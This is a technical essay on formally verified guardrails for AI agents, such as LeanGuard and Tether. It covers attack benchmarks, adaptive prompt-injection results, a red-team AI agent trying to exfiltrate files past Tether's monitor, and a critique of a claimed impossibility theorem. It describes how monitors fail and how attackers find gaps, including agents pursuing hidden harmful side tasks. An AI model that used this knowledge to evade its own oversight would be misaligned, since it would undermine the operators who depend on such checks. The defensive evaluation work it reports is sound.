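Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because the proof checker rejects any invalid attempt, so they have to try again. Apart from rare bugs in the checker's kernel, invalid proofs are rejected, but no checker rejects a formal model because it describes the wrong program.

*SysMoBench* (2025) tests how well AI systems write formal models of real software in TLA+. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use this language to describe systems that do many things at once. The simplest task is to model a spinlock, a lock that makes a program wait by repeatedly checking whether it may continue. Tolmach and Klaus report that formal models written by leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code.

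One failure involved etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep copies on several computers consistent. Claude returned essentially the formal model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In another case, the real ZooKeeper software replaced a server's old vote when a new one arrived, but the formal model kept both.

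Small choices like this can also ruin a formal model of the refund gate. If an AI represents refunds as a set of (order, amount) pairs, two $30 refunds on order 17 become a single element, because a set can't contain duplicates. The total in the formal model is then $30, although the customer has received $60. Replaying a few dozen real refunds through the formal model would probably reveal this error before anyone spent time on a proof.

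In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents copied functions from CPython's source code into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before they tried to prove anything, and a different agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed review, and the accepted work covered 16% of CPython. The copies reproduce details such as C's wrap-around arithmetic, which the `Int` version of the refund gate leaves out. The project also produced 418 bug reports, of which about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

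The five kinds of link leave different things for the shop to trust:

| Link | The proof is about | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Running the verified definition (LeanGuard) | The function that makes the decision | Lean's compiler and the code around the function |
| Mechanical translation (Aeneas) | A Lean version of the Rust source | The translator, the Rust compiler, and hand-written formal models of unsupported functions |
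| Refinement (seL4) | The source code and its match with the formal model | The compiler, the processor, and the formal account of the programming language |
| Proof about compiled code (Anthropic and Theorem) | The machine code | The formal model of the processor and operating system |
| Differential testing (Cedar) | A separate formal model | The assumption that the tests reached every kind of input on which the two could differ |

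For a new gate as small as the shop's, running the verified definition is the obvious choice. If the gate already exists in another language, differential testing is the easiest place to start, and the shop can add a translation or a refinement proof for the parts that handle money.

### LeanGuard's rules and evidence

In LeanGuard, the agent makes ordinary tool calls and never writes rules or proofs. A host program intercepts each call and treats it as untrusted. LeanGuard's adapter reads the current records directly from the shop's systems, validates the arguments and works out the facts that the rules need. It is ordinary code, whereas VeriGuard leaves the adapter's job to a language model. LeanGuard's adapter also stores a fingerprint of the relevant records so that later checks can detect changes. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a planted note can't establish that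 the customer has agreed to something.

A policy has three kinds of rules. Permits name the kinds of action that the agent may take, requirements add conditions, and forbids block actions outright. LeanGuard combines them as follows:

allow ⇔ at least one applicable permit holds, and every applicable requirement holds, and no applicable forbid holds, and no rule produces an error.

The condition about errors makes the evaluation fail-closed, meaning that missing or malformed data leads to a denial. Suppose the shop allows refunds only for orders that are not under dispute, and the dispute field is missing from an order's record. A simple evaluator might read the missing value as "false" and allow the refund. LeanGuard treats the missing value as an error and denies the call.

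Rules can also refer to the history through the operators "yesterday", "once" and "since". A rule can restrict these operators to a time window, or to events that involve the same customer, conversation or order. Without the restriction to the same order, a refund on order 18 could use up the customer's confirmation for order 17.

The adapter needs a description of what each tool does. For DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues wrote contracts for 199 tools that specify the permitted arguments and the effects of each call. LeanGuard blocks any call whose effect the contract can't determine. It blocked 5,792 calls for this reason, nearly half of them general shell commands. This default is safe, but it makes LeanGuard a poor fit for coding agents, which depend on such commands.

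Confirmations have their own records. The host prepares a proposal that fixes the action, its arguments, the fingerprint of the records, and the details shown to the customer. A confirmation counts only if it matches that proposal and the agent hasn't already used it. LeanGuard's theorem covers these checks, but not the step that turns a customer's "yes, go ahead" in a conversation into a confirmation record. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and an audit found some faulty records, including one kind that left out the customer's payment limit. A real shop could avoid interpreting a conversation by showing the customer a screen with a button.

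### LeanGuard's theorem

Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of LeanGuard's policy language separately from the program that evaluates its rules, using LeanLTL, an existing Lean library for temporal logic. They proved that for every formula and every history, the evaluator returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the LeanLTL version of the formula. They then extended the result to the complete decision, including the condition about errors.

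LeanLTL describes the future, whereas guardrail rules concern the past, so the translation runs through the history from the newest event to the oldest. "Once" becomes "eventually", "yesterday" becomes "next", and "since" becomes "until". Take the earlier rule that each confirmation counts for one refund, Y(no refund S confirm), and this history:

refund of $20, refund of $30, confirmation.

The agent has just asked for the $20 refund. "Next" moves to the $30 refund, and from there the rule requires "no refund until a confirmation". The $30 event is a refund, so the condition fails before the check reaches the confirmation, and LeanGuard denies the $20 refund. The evaluator has to reach the same answer by its own method.

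Unlike the trivial theorem `repeats`, which compared the gate's check with itself, this theorem compares two different definitions. If a programmer mixed up the order of events in the evaluator, the proof would fail. But it could still succeed if the same misunderstanding affected both definitions.

Lean checks the proofs when the developers build the policy, so checking them doesn't slow down individual calls. A script also rejects any exported theorem that depends on `sorry` or a non-standard axiom. After the experiments, the researchers replayed the recorded calls in Lean and all 7,720 decisions matched, which is some evidence that the compiled program and the definition agree.

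### How LeanGuard performed

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five small Qwen language models, some of which can run on a phone. On τ²-bench, which has ordinary customers and no attackers, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that changed records and broke the Lean policy, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With LeanGuard, no forbidden call went through. The true unguarded count may be higher, because a replay can't show whether the customer had agreed.

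The researchers point out that this zero follows from the design, because LeanGuard carries out only the calls it allows. A more independent measure is the share of conversations that a language-model judge flagged for violating the written policy. It fell from 9.7% to 6.5%, and some of the remaining flags were mistakes. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 70.9% with it when each denial came with an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop was larger in the retail tasks, from 73.9% to 66.0%.

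Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped, 72 were denied needlessly because the adapter mishandled the precision of prices. LeanGuard fails closed, so these faults blocked calls instead of letting bad ones through.

DTap includes attacks. In direct ones the user gives the agent harmful instructions, and in indirect ones the instructions are in text that the agent reads. The researchers gave the agents permission to read records but not to change them:

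| DTap result | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Telecom only: direct attacks that succeeded | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Telecom only: legitimate tasks completed | 75.1% | 75.3% |

These rates leave out about 10% of the unguarded episodes and 14% of the guarded ones, mostly because the conversation grew too long or the benchmark's judge failed.

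The read-only setting explains much of the result. In travel, finance and legal work, no direct attack succeeded, but neither did any legitimate task. A gate that denied every change to a record would have done about as well without a theorem. Telecom gives a fairer picture of how much the gate interferes with legitimate work, but only because its legitimate tasks rarely need to change anything. τ²-bench has many legitimate changes but no attacks, and this version of DTap tests attacks without permitting any changes. Guarding a refund agent requires separating harmful changes from legitimate ones, and neither experiment shows how well LeanGuard does this when the agent may make both.

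The 289 attacks that still succeeded on DTap did their damage through the agent's replies, for example with a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. LeanGuard had allowed no tool calls in 158 of them and only calls that read data in the other 131.

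## Testing a verified guardrail against attackers

LeanGuard's theorem doesn't cover replies, so the attacks that got past LeanGuard didn't contradict the theorem. If a proof is correct and its assumptions hold, the gate will decide as proved. Attack tests are therefore most useful for checking whether those assumptions hold in the live system.

### Where the bugs in verified software lay

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty network traffic and file errors, and found 16 bugs:

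| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the verified part and the operating system | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed when only part had arrived |
| Verification tools | 3 | After an interruption, a tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | The specification didn't require the system to carry out a repeated request only once |

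Researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in verified systems, including in the verified protocols themselves. They found no protocol errors, although mature systems without proofs have many. The bugs were where verified code meets everything else. These parts usually came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of what must be correct for the proofs to hold.

In a guardrail, the corresponding parts are the adapter and the code that forwards approved calls. One of the three systems applied an update again whenever the network delivered it twice. The refund agent could have the same problem, because the proof about reservations assumes that the payment service pays each request at most once. The shop can check that assumption by sending the same request twice to a test version of the service.

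Fonseca and colleagues also built a toolkit that tests only these interfaces, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed it with those bugs in mind, so the figure doesn't predict how many bugs it would find in another system.

Compilers show the same pattern. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, a verified compiler, they found six bugs that produced wrong code in a front end that the proof didn't cover. Two more arose because the formal description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction.

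The researchers found bugs in the optimising stages of every compiler they tested except CompCert, whose optimising stages were verified. This is strong evidence that the proof made a difference, since the test programs mainly targeted those stages and the researchers used about six years of processor time testing CompCert. CompCert's main developer responded to the bug reports by extending the proof to some of the front end.

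A 2026 experiment on Lean code had a similar result. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent ran lean-zip on 105 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. Besides the crash in the unverified archive reader, the agent found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs depend on. A gate that runs its verified definition also depends on that runtime.

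### One test for each assumption

The shop can test the assumptions behind its refund gate separately:

| Assumption | Test | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund goes through the gate | In a test copy, switch the gate off and try every tool. In the live system, compare the payment service's own records with the gate's log | A refund with no matching approval |
| The adapter reports the truth | Create orders with known prices, earlier refunds and missing fields, and compare the adapter's facts with the known values | Any difference, above all a refunded total that is too low |
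| The policy covers the harm | Ask testers to get money that the shop doesn't owe them, using anything the threat model allows | A loss, even if the gate correctly allowed every call |
| Legitimate tasks still work | Run the same ordinary requests with and without the gate, both in peace and under attack | A task that succeeds only without the gate |

Comparing records can reveal a route nobody had thought of. For example, if an old script still has its own password for the payment service, the service's records will show refunds that the gate never approved.

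The first two tests don't require the tester to fool the language model. The theorem covers any sequence of calls, so a short program can replace the language model and send the gate whatever calls the tester chooses. This takes less work than writing persuasive text, and it's a harder test, because an attack that the language model ignores never reaches the gate. Narisetty and colleagues had this problem when they tested a guardrail on office tasks. No attack succeeded even without the guardrail, because their small language model only answered the user's question, so the results couldn't show whether the guardrail worked.

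Testers need a definition of harm that doesn't come from the policy. If they count only forbidden calls that go through, a correct gate will always score zero, because the theorem already rules those calls out. Counting the shop's losses can reveal harm that the policy allows, such as a full refund for a parcel the customer never sent back. The shop then has to add a rule or list the case as one that the gate doesn't cover.

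The test requests should also be as vague as real ones. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, sorted requests by how much the user had spelled out. Attacks succeeded far more often when the agent had to work out what to do from what it read, as a refund agent must when an employee tells it to "deal with this complaint".

Before trusting a clean result, the shop should also make sure that its testers could have found a fault. As in a mutation test of a proof, it can remove one of the gate's checks in a copy of the system, without telling the testers which, and see whether they notice.

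### Attackers who adapt

Adaptive attackers defeat many defences that pass fixed test sets. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks broke twelve published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. For most of the twelve, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

Experiments from 2026 support this. In AutoDojo, a language model keeps revising an attack, using only each version's success rate as feedback. Ma and colleagues tested it against ten defences and five language models. When GPT-4o-mini drove the agent, five of the defences kept the success rate of the benchmark's fixed attacks close to zero, but the revised attacks got past all of these except Progent, which checks tool calls against rules. PIGuard, a classifier, had stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the revised ones.

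*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that had done well on fixed attacks. That figure comes from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rate across all cases is probably lower.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether defences could stop a language model from revealing secrets. An AI agent refined its attacks over hundreds of rounds, making more than 20,000 attempts against nine configurations of defences. Every defence that relied on the language model to protect itself eventually failed. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attempts when ordinary application code checked each answer before the user received it.

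These results favour fixed rules outside the language model, but the evidence for such rules is still thin. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company bases its own tools on this kind of defence, tested Progent against adaptive attacks. Without Progent, 25.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 4.2% of standard attacks and 2.6% of adaptive attacks with it. The adaptive attacks may have done worse than the standard ones simply because they were weak. The researchers suspect that their changes to the attacks also made the agent less likely to obey, and they conclude only that Progent withstood this test. Progent also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

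An automated attacker may also fail because it has no successes to learn from. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training language models to resist injections, tested an attacker that improves by building on its successful attacks. Against most combinations of language model and defence, the attacker never succeeded and so couldn't improve. The paper rightly does not count those runs as evidence of robustness.

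CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a better design. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with testers from AISI to develop attacks on a random selection of tasks, then measured them on held-back tasks. Against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. Because the test tasks were held back, the 81% can't be a result of tuning the attacks to them. The method is still current, although the model is long out of date. CAISI also recommends a separate success rate for each kind of harm, because an average gives an unwanted but harmless email the same weight as the theft of a user's files.

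### Tether and its seven invariants

Tether's developers, at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, proved properties of its policy and then attacked the part that the proofs don't cover. Tether handles each command that the agent proposes in four steps:

1. Tether runs the command in a disposable sandbox. Changes to files go into a temporary layer, and a proxy holds outgoing network requests.
2. A component called Isolate records what the command asks the operating system to do and translates this into abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload.
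3. The Lean policy allows or denies each action, using the labels on the files and on the agent's working memory.
4. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them. It releases a network request if the policy has allowed everything up to that point.

The policy for the experiments has 24 rules. The developers had a language model write proofs of seven invariants, which are properties that no allowed action can break. Lean checked them for every starting state and for traces of any length:

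| Invariant | What it guarantees about abstract actions |
|---|---|
| No secret access | If the agent starts without secret data, none ever enters its working memory |
| No tainted escalation | Once the agent has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it can't gain higher privileges |
| System integrity | The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions |
| No tainted protected edits | Once the agent has seen such data, it can't change any protected file except caches |
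| No exfiltration | Secret data stays on the local network, and sensitive data reaches only that network and the application's own services |
| Host blocklist | The agent can't send anything to a blocked host |
| Host allowlist | If a task lists its permitted hosts, the agent can't contact any others outside the local network and the application's services |

These theorems differ in how much they prove beyond what the policy already states. For "no secret access" and "no exfiltration", the developers defined where data travels separately from the labels that the policy reads, so the proof would fail if the labels didn't follow the data. The blocklist theorem nearly restates two rules, one for sending data and one for uploading files, though its proof also confirms that no other rule overrides them.

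### Attacking the translation

All seven theorems are about abstract actions, so what they guarantee about the agent's real actions depends on Isolate's translation. If Isolate misses the step that copies the confidential inventory into the status report, the report keeps the label Public. The policy then allows the upload, even though every theorem is still true.

The developers looked for such mistakes with a form of differential testing. A generator produces a random plan of file operations, such as copying the inventory into a temporary file, adding that file to the report and uploading the report. One program turns the plan directly into abstract actions, which give the correct labels and decision. Another turns the plan into a real script, choosing at random among the many ways to carry out each step in Linux. Isolate runs the script and infers the actions. If the resulting labels or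 decision differ from the correct ones, Isolate has made a mistake.

Adapters are hard to test, usually because nobody knows the right answer for an arbitrary input. Tether's developers avoid this problem by choosing the answer first and generating an input to match. The shop could do the same by choosing a set of facts about an order, generating the database records that should lead to them, and checking whether the adapter reports those facts. This method can't test mechanisms that nobody has programmed into the generator. The developers also don't report how many plans they ran, so the size of the search is unknown.

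An AI agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, then tried to get past the whole system. It had ten tasks in an artificial environment, five to send out a confidential file and five to change a protected one. It had up to 15 rounds per task and up to 30 executed commands per round. A second instance of the same model discarded any command that fell outside what Tether can trace, and the attacker had to try something else.

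40% of attacks succeeded against the first version of Tether. The developers found and closed gaps in Isolate, including a type of file link that it didn't trace. After three iterations, the success rate was 0%.

The drop from 40% shows that the translation had gaps an attacker could find, even though the theorems were true. The final 0% is weaker evidence, because the developers had used these attack rounds to find and fix the faults. A fair final score would need new tasks, and preferably another attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra, which compromised AISI's hardest simulated network, might find gaps that Gemini 3.8 Flash missed.

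### How to read "344 of 344"

The main experiment replayed recorded sessions from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some sessions an agent did only its assigned work, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. For comparison, the developers tested Auto Mode, the feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model judges each command:

| Guardrail | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Legitimate sessions blocked | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | Legitimate sessions blocked |
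|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 35.3% | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 legitimate sessions (4.7%). It did much better than the judge on MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, the judge with the policy missed two attacks but stopped only a third as many legitimate sessions as Tether.

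Figures like these depend on which sessions the developers left out. They dropped sessions they couldn't replay, for example because they couldn't imitate an outside service. They then kept only sessions in which every action ran in the foreground and had a counterpart in the formal model. The 344 attacks are therefore all ones that Tether can trace, and the 100% applies only to them.

Some of the other sessions can't be judged without understanding their content, as when an agent adds malicious code to a file that it may edit. According to *Tether*, no formal monitor could handle these sessions, which are 28.2% of sessions in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena. It isn't clear which total these percentages refer to, or how many of the sessions are attacks. If the same shares applied to all attacks, Tether could stop at most 72% of them on MonitoringBenchHonest and 78% on LinuxArena.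 The comparison with Auto Mode leaves out these sessions, where a language-model judge might have the greatest advantage.

A further 36.3% of MonitoringBenchHonest sessions and 71.5% of LinuxArena sessions use background processes or databases, whose effects Tether doesn't yet trace. Tether can intercept these with a stricter policy that prohibits both, but that policy would also stop legitimate work that needs a database. The 4.7% figure doesn't account for this, because it comes from sessions that used neither background processes nor databases.

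The reader should also find out whether the developers tuned the policy on the test data, as Tether's developers did. A language model proposed rules, the developers ran them on benchmark sessions, and the model revised them until the policy satisfied the invariants without blocking too much legitimate work. Their one precaution was to set each task's permitted files and hosts from the description of the legitimate work, without using the harmful instructions. Even so, the figures partly measure how well the rules fit these sessions. Developers can avoid this by writing the policy with one set of sessions and reporting results on another, as CAISI did with its attacks. The tuning doesn't affect the seven proofs, because they don't depend on test data.

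Timeouts can distort both rates. When the sandbox ran out of time, Tether's developers scored the session as allowed, which counted against Tether if the session was an attack and in its favor if the work was legitimate. This scoring made almost no difference. Only one attack timed out, after Tether had already blocked it, and the false positive rate barely changed when they left out the legitimate sessions that had timed out or had no score. A live monitor should deny a command it couldn't finish checking, and timeouts on legitimate work would then count as false positives.

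In 50 of the 74 false positives, the agent edited a protected file that the task hadn't mentioned, sometimes while installing a package, and in 7 it contacted an undeclared host. The developers consider these 57 denials correct under the policy. In the other 17, a broad search opened secret files along with everything else, and Tether had to treat those files as read by the agent.

Whether a 4.7% false positive rate is low depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are attacks and Tether blocks all of them. It also blocks about 465 of the 9,990 legitimate sessions, so about 98% of the sessions it blocks are harmless. If staff have to review every blocked session, they may soon start approving them without looking.

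### What zero failures can show

Suppose that every attack has the same chance p of getting past Tether, independently of the others. The chance that none of 344 attacks succeeds is then (1 − p)³⁴⁴. The largest p that still gives this result a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)³⁴⁴ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0087, or about 0.9%.

The rule of three, a quicker approximation, also gives about 0.9% (3/344). Even if this calculation were right, an attacker could still have a 0.9% chance of success per attempt, and so a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

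The 344 sessions aren't independent, though, because many share the same goal. MonitoringBenchHonest has only 4 harmful side tasks and LinuxArena has 81. If sessions with the same side task always succeeded or failed together, there would be at most 85 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise to 3.5%. For the ten red-team tasks, the exact upper bound is 26%. The rule of three gives 30%, but it is a rough approximation for so few tasks.

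Repeated attempts aren't independent either. When CAISI tried five kinds of attack 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 would have been nearly 100%. It reached only 80% because some attacks were much harder than others, and repeating a hard one didn't help much.

The calculation is not meaningful for an adaptive attacker. The people who made the recorded attacks weren't trying to get past Tether, and a replayed session can't respond to a denial. A real attacker would use each denial to choose the next attempt. Because a gate is deterministic, an attack that works once will keep working until somebody closes the gap, so its success rate may go from 0% to 100% in a day.

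For a gate, a list of the gaps testers found is more useful than a percentage. For each gap, the list should include the assumption that failed, the correction and a test that would detect the gap if it came back. The number of attempts is still worth reporting, along with who made them, what they knew and how long they had, because finding nothing in an afternoon is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in three months.

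### What to repeat after a change

Some changes invalidate a proof and others affect only the tests:

| What changes | Proof | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in the policy | Prove the affected theorems again | Coverage of harm, legitimate tasks |
| A tool, another agent or a way to pay | Extend the formal model and prove the theorems again | All four |
| The adapter, the database or the payment service | Nothing, unless a proof covers that code | Mediation, adapter |
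| The language model or its instructions | Nothing | Legitimate tasks, and attacks on anything the gate doesn't check |
| Lean, its compiler or its runtime | Check the existing proofs again | Adapter, and differential tests of the rebuilt gate |
| The threat model | Prove the theorems again if the attacker can now do something that the formal model leaves out | Every test that the new power affects |

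The refund theorem doesn't mention the language model, so it still holds when the model is replaced. The tests have to be repeated, because a new model may phrase its calls differently and complete fewer tasks, or be easier to talk into false promises. Repeating the old attacks isn't enough. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI tested resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor, but new attacks succeeded against it 81% of the time.

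How much of the testing to repeat also depends on what the agent can do. A more capable language model gains little power over the refund gate, but under Tether it might find a gap in Isolate. For an agent that runs arbitrary commands, the operator should repeat the mediation and adapter tests with every new language model, even if nothing else has changed.

According to Trail of Bits, the flaw behind the short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Suppliers whose proofs rely on native calculation should therefore recheck them with a corrected version.

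Some of the assumptions can fail without a deliberate change. A password may end up in a log, or a database copy may start to lag. The shop should therefore compare payments with approvals every day, and run the adapter tests on a schedule as well as after each release.

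## Judging theorems that say guardrails must fail

In June 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The refund gate has a proof that no sequence of calls can exceed its limit. To find out whether the two results conflict, one has to find the theorem and compare it with what was announced, as one would for a claim that a guardrail works.

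### Vassilev's theorem

Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist, wrote the proof and posted it as a preprint in December 2025. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his article in May 2026. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) counts approval workflows and policy engines as guardrails, so Vassilev means the result to cover gates as well as classifiers.

A policy Π divides prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and Γ is the set it deems unacceptable. Γ is infinite, because anyone can lengthen an unacceptable prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. A checker C takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and C(T, p) = 1 only if T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The main theorem is:

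for every checker C there is a true statement T such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. As an example of T he gives "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable". The proof, however, uses a different statement:

every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

It adapts a 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. In outline:

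1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Because Γ is infinite, the statement is true of infinitely many prompts in Γ.
2. Write a search program that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
3. The number n appears once in the search program and takes up about log₂ n bits. The rest has a fixed length, so for large n the whole program is much shorter than n bits.
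4. If the search program ever output a prompt x, then a program shorter than n bits would output x, and the checker would have accepted a false statement. By definition it never does.
5. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of the statement for any prompt in Γ, although the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

This argument works, but it concerns the length of programs, and a guardrail doesn't need to compute the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt. Suppose a filter blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb". For infinitely many of these prompts, no checker can prove that a short program couldn't have produced them. The filter still blocks them all, because it only has to search for the word.

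The counterpart here to the "always allow" test for positive theorems is to replace the guardrail with one that blocks every prompt. Γ then contains all prompts, and Vassilev's theorem still holds with the same proof, but no prompt gets through. The theorem therefore can't imply that some prompt gets past every guardrail, and is mis-stated.

The second step has another problem. To go through Γ, the search program must be able to list the unacceptable prompts. If it can, every unacceptable prompt eventually appears on the list, which proves it unacceptable. The proof thus assumes that the statement in Vassilev's example is provable whenever it is true. He could drop this assumption by searching all strings instead of Γ, but the unprovable statement would still be about program length.

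A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length and so make Γ finite. Its proof has two cases. In one, short programs can output every prompt in Γ, so the statement is false for every prompt. The theorem's conclusion is that some true statement has no proof, and this case supplies no such statement. Vassilev nevertheless considers the case settled, because no checker will accept a proof of a false statement. Because Γ is finite, a table could in principle hold the policy's answer for every prompt, although nobody could build one that large.

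### Which comes first, the policy or the checker

In Vassilev's theorem the statement comes after the checker. The search program contains the checker, so a longer checker needs a larger n and hence a different statement. Many impossibility results have this form, and three claims that sound alike differ only in the order of choices:

- For every checker, there is some policy that it fails to enforce.
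- There is some policy that no checker can enforce.
- For every policy and every checker, some input defeats the checker.

The first claim is true but has little practical effect, since nobody needs one checker for all policies. The second is also true, and it matters to anyone who has such a policy. People are likely to take the third from NIST's announcement, but the refund gate is a counterexample.

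A diagonal argument proves the first two. Take three checkers and three inputs, and choose a policy that disagrees with each checker about one input:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker 1 | **Allow** | Deny | Allow |
| Checker 2 | Deny | **Deny** | Allow |
| Checker 3 | Allow | Allow | **Allow** |
| The new policy | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |

Checker 1 allows input 1 and checker 3 allows input 3, so the policy forbids both inputs. Checker 2 denies input 2, so the policy permits it. Each checker is therefore wrong at least once, but anyone who has seen the policy can write a fourth checker that gets every input right.

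If the list contains every possible program that always answers "allow" or "deny", the construction gives a single policy that no program can enforce, which proves the second claim. But that policy is designed only to disagree with the checkers, so the argument doesn't apply to a policy that somebody chose for other reasons.

The shop chose its refund policy before anyone wrote the gate. For each call, the gate looks up an order, adds two numbers and makes two comparisons. This finite check decides every possible amount, even though there are infinitely many. `limit` rules out wrongly allowed calls and the companion theorem about legitimate refunds rules out wrongly denied ones, so a diagonal argument cannot construct a call that the gate decides incorrectly.

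### Rice's theorem and refusing undecided cases

Some ordinary policies do defeat every checker. Suppose the shop lets an agent write programs that analyse sales, provided the programs never issue a refund. A checker must read each program before it runs and decide whether it would ever issue one.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out a perfect checker of this kind. It concerns properties of what a program does, not how its text looks. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

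The reason is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Given any calculation that issues no refunds itself, one can write a program that runs it and then issues a refund. This program breaks the shop's rule exactly when the calculation stops, so a perfect checker for the rule would solve the halting problem.

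*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. In tests, it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without performing the forbidden action, which doesn't settle whether it ever will.

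Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that decides whether any given program is safe, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre on existential risk, made this point against an earlier paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, which used the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues also assumed that a superintelligent machine might run any program, and CSER replies that engineers could build one that runs only some programs.

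A checker can also refuse whatever it can't decide, because a safety theorem doesn't require it to allow everything that is permitted. Pérez-Acle writes this as

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

where P is the set of permitted programs, A the set that the checker admits, and O the set that it must admit for the system to be useful. A checker that always answers can satisfy the condition exactly if some decidable set A lies between O and P. For the sales programs, A could be all programs that contain no refund command and cannot load other code. Linux uses a less crude version for extensions to its kernel: a verifier admits only those it can prove safe.

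A rule that refuses unsafe models can also refuse safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens in small formal models with three to five states. The simplest rule, which accepts a model only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it, accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. An exact check was possible for models this small and would have accepted all the safe ones.

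A checker for programs in general that relies on finite proofs and never approves an unsafe program must fail to approve some safe ones. For any such checker, one can write a program that searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept, and misbehaves if it finds one. The checker can never approve this program, so the program is safe because it never misbehaves. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each program was about 940 characters longer than its checker.

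Such cases seem rare unless somebody sets out to create them. Running each of 2.2 million random programs for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one, excluding programs whose behaviour could not be established. But an attacker could write a program that waits 129 steps before doing anything unsafe.

A time limit makes every case decidable, since the checker can run the program until the limit and see what happens. But a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts, so a checker that always answers much sooner than the limit will sometimes be wrong. *Tether* avoids this problem by checking each command after running it in a sandbox.

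Pérez-Acle's title is as pessimistic as NIST's announcement, but his theorem supports the title, and he lists the conditions under which the theorem applies. The first is that the agent submits code in a language that can express any computation. The refund agent submits two numbers rather than code, so it doesn't meet this condition.

### When the rules themselves are incomplete

A better argument for NIST's conclusion starts with the choice of rules. The refund limit covers only one of the outcomes the shop's owners would object to. The shop can add a rule for each loss its testers find, but somebody may then find another. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev similarly describes Gödel's result as showing that adding statements to a theory fixes one gap and leaves another.

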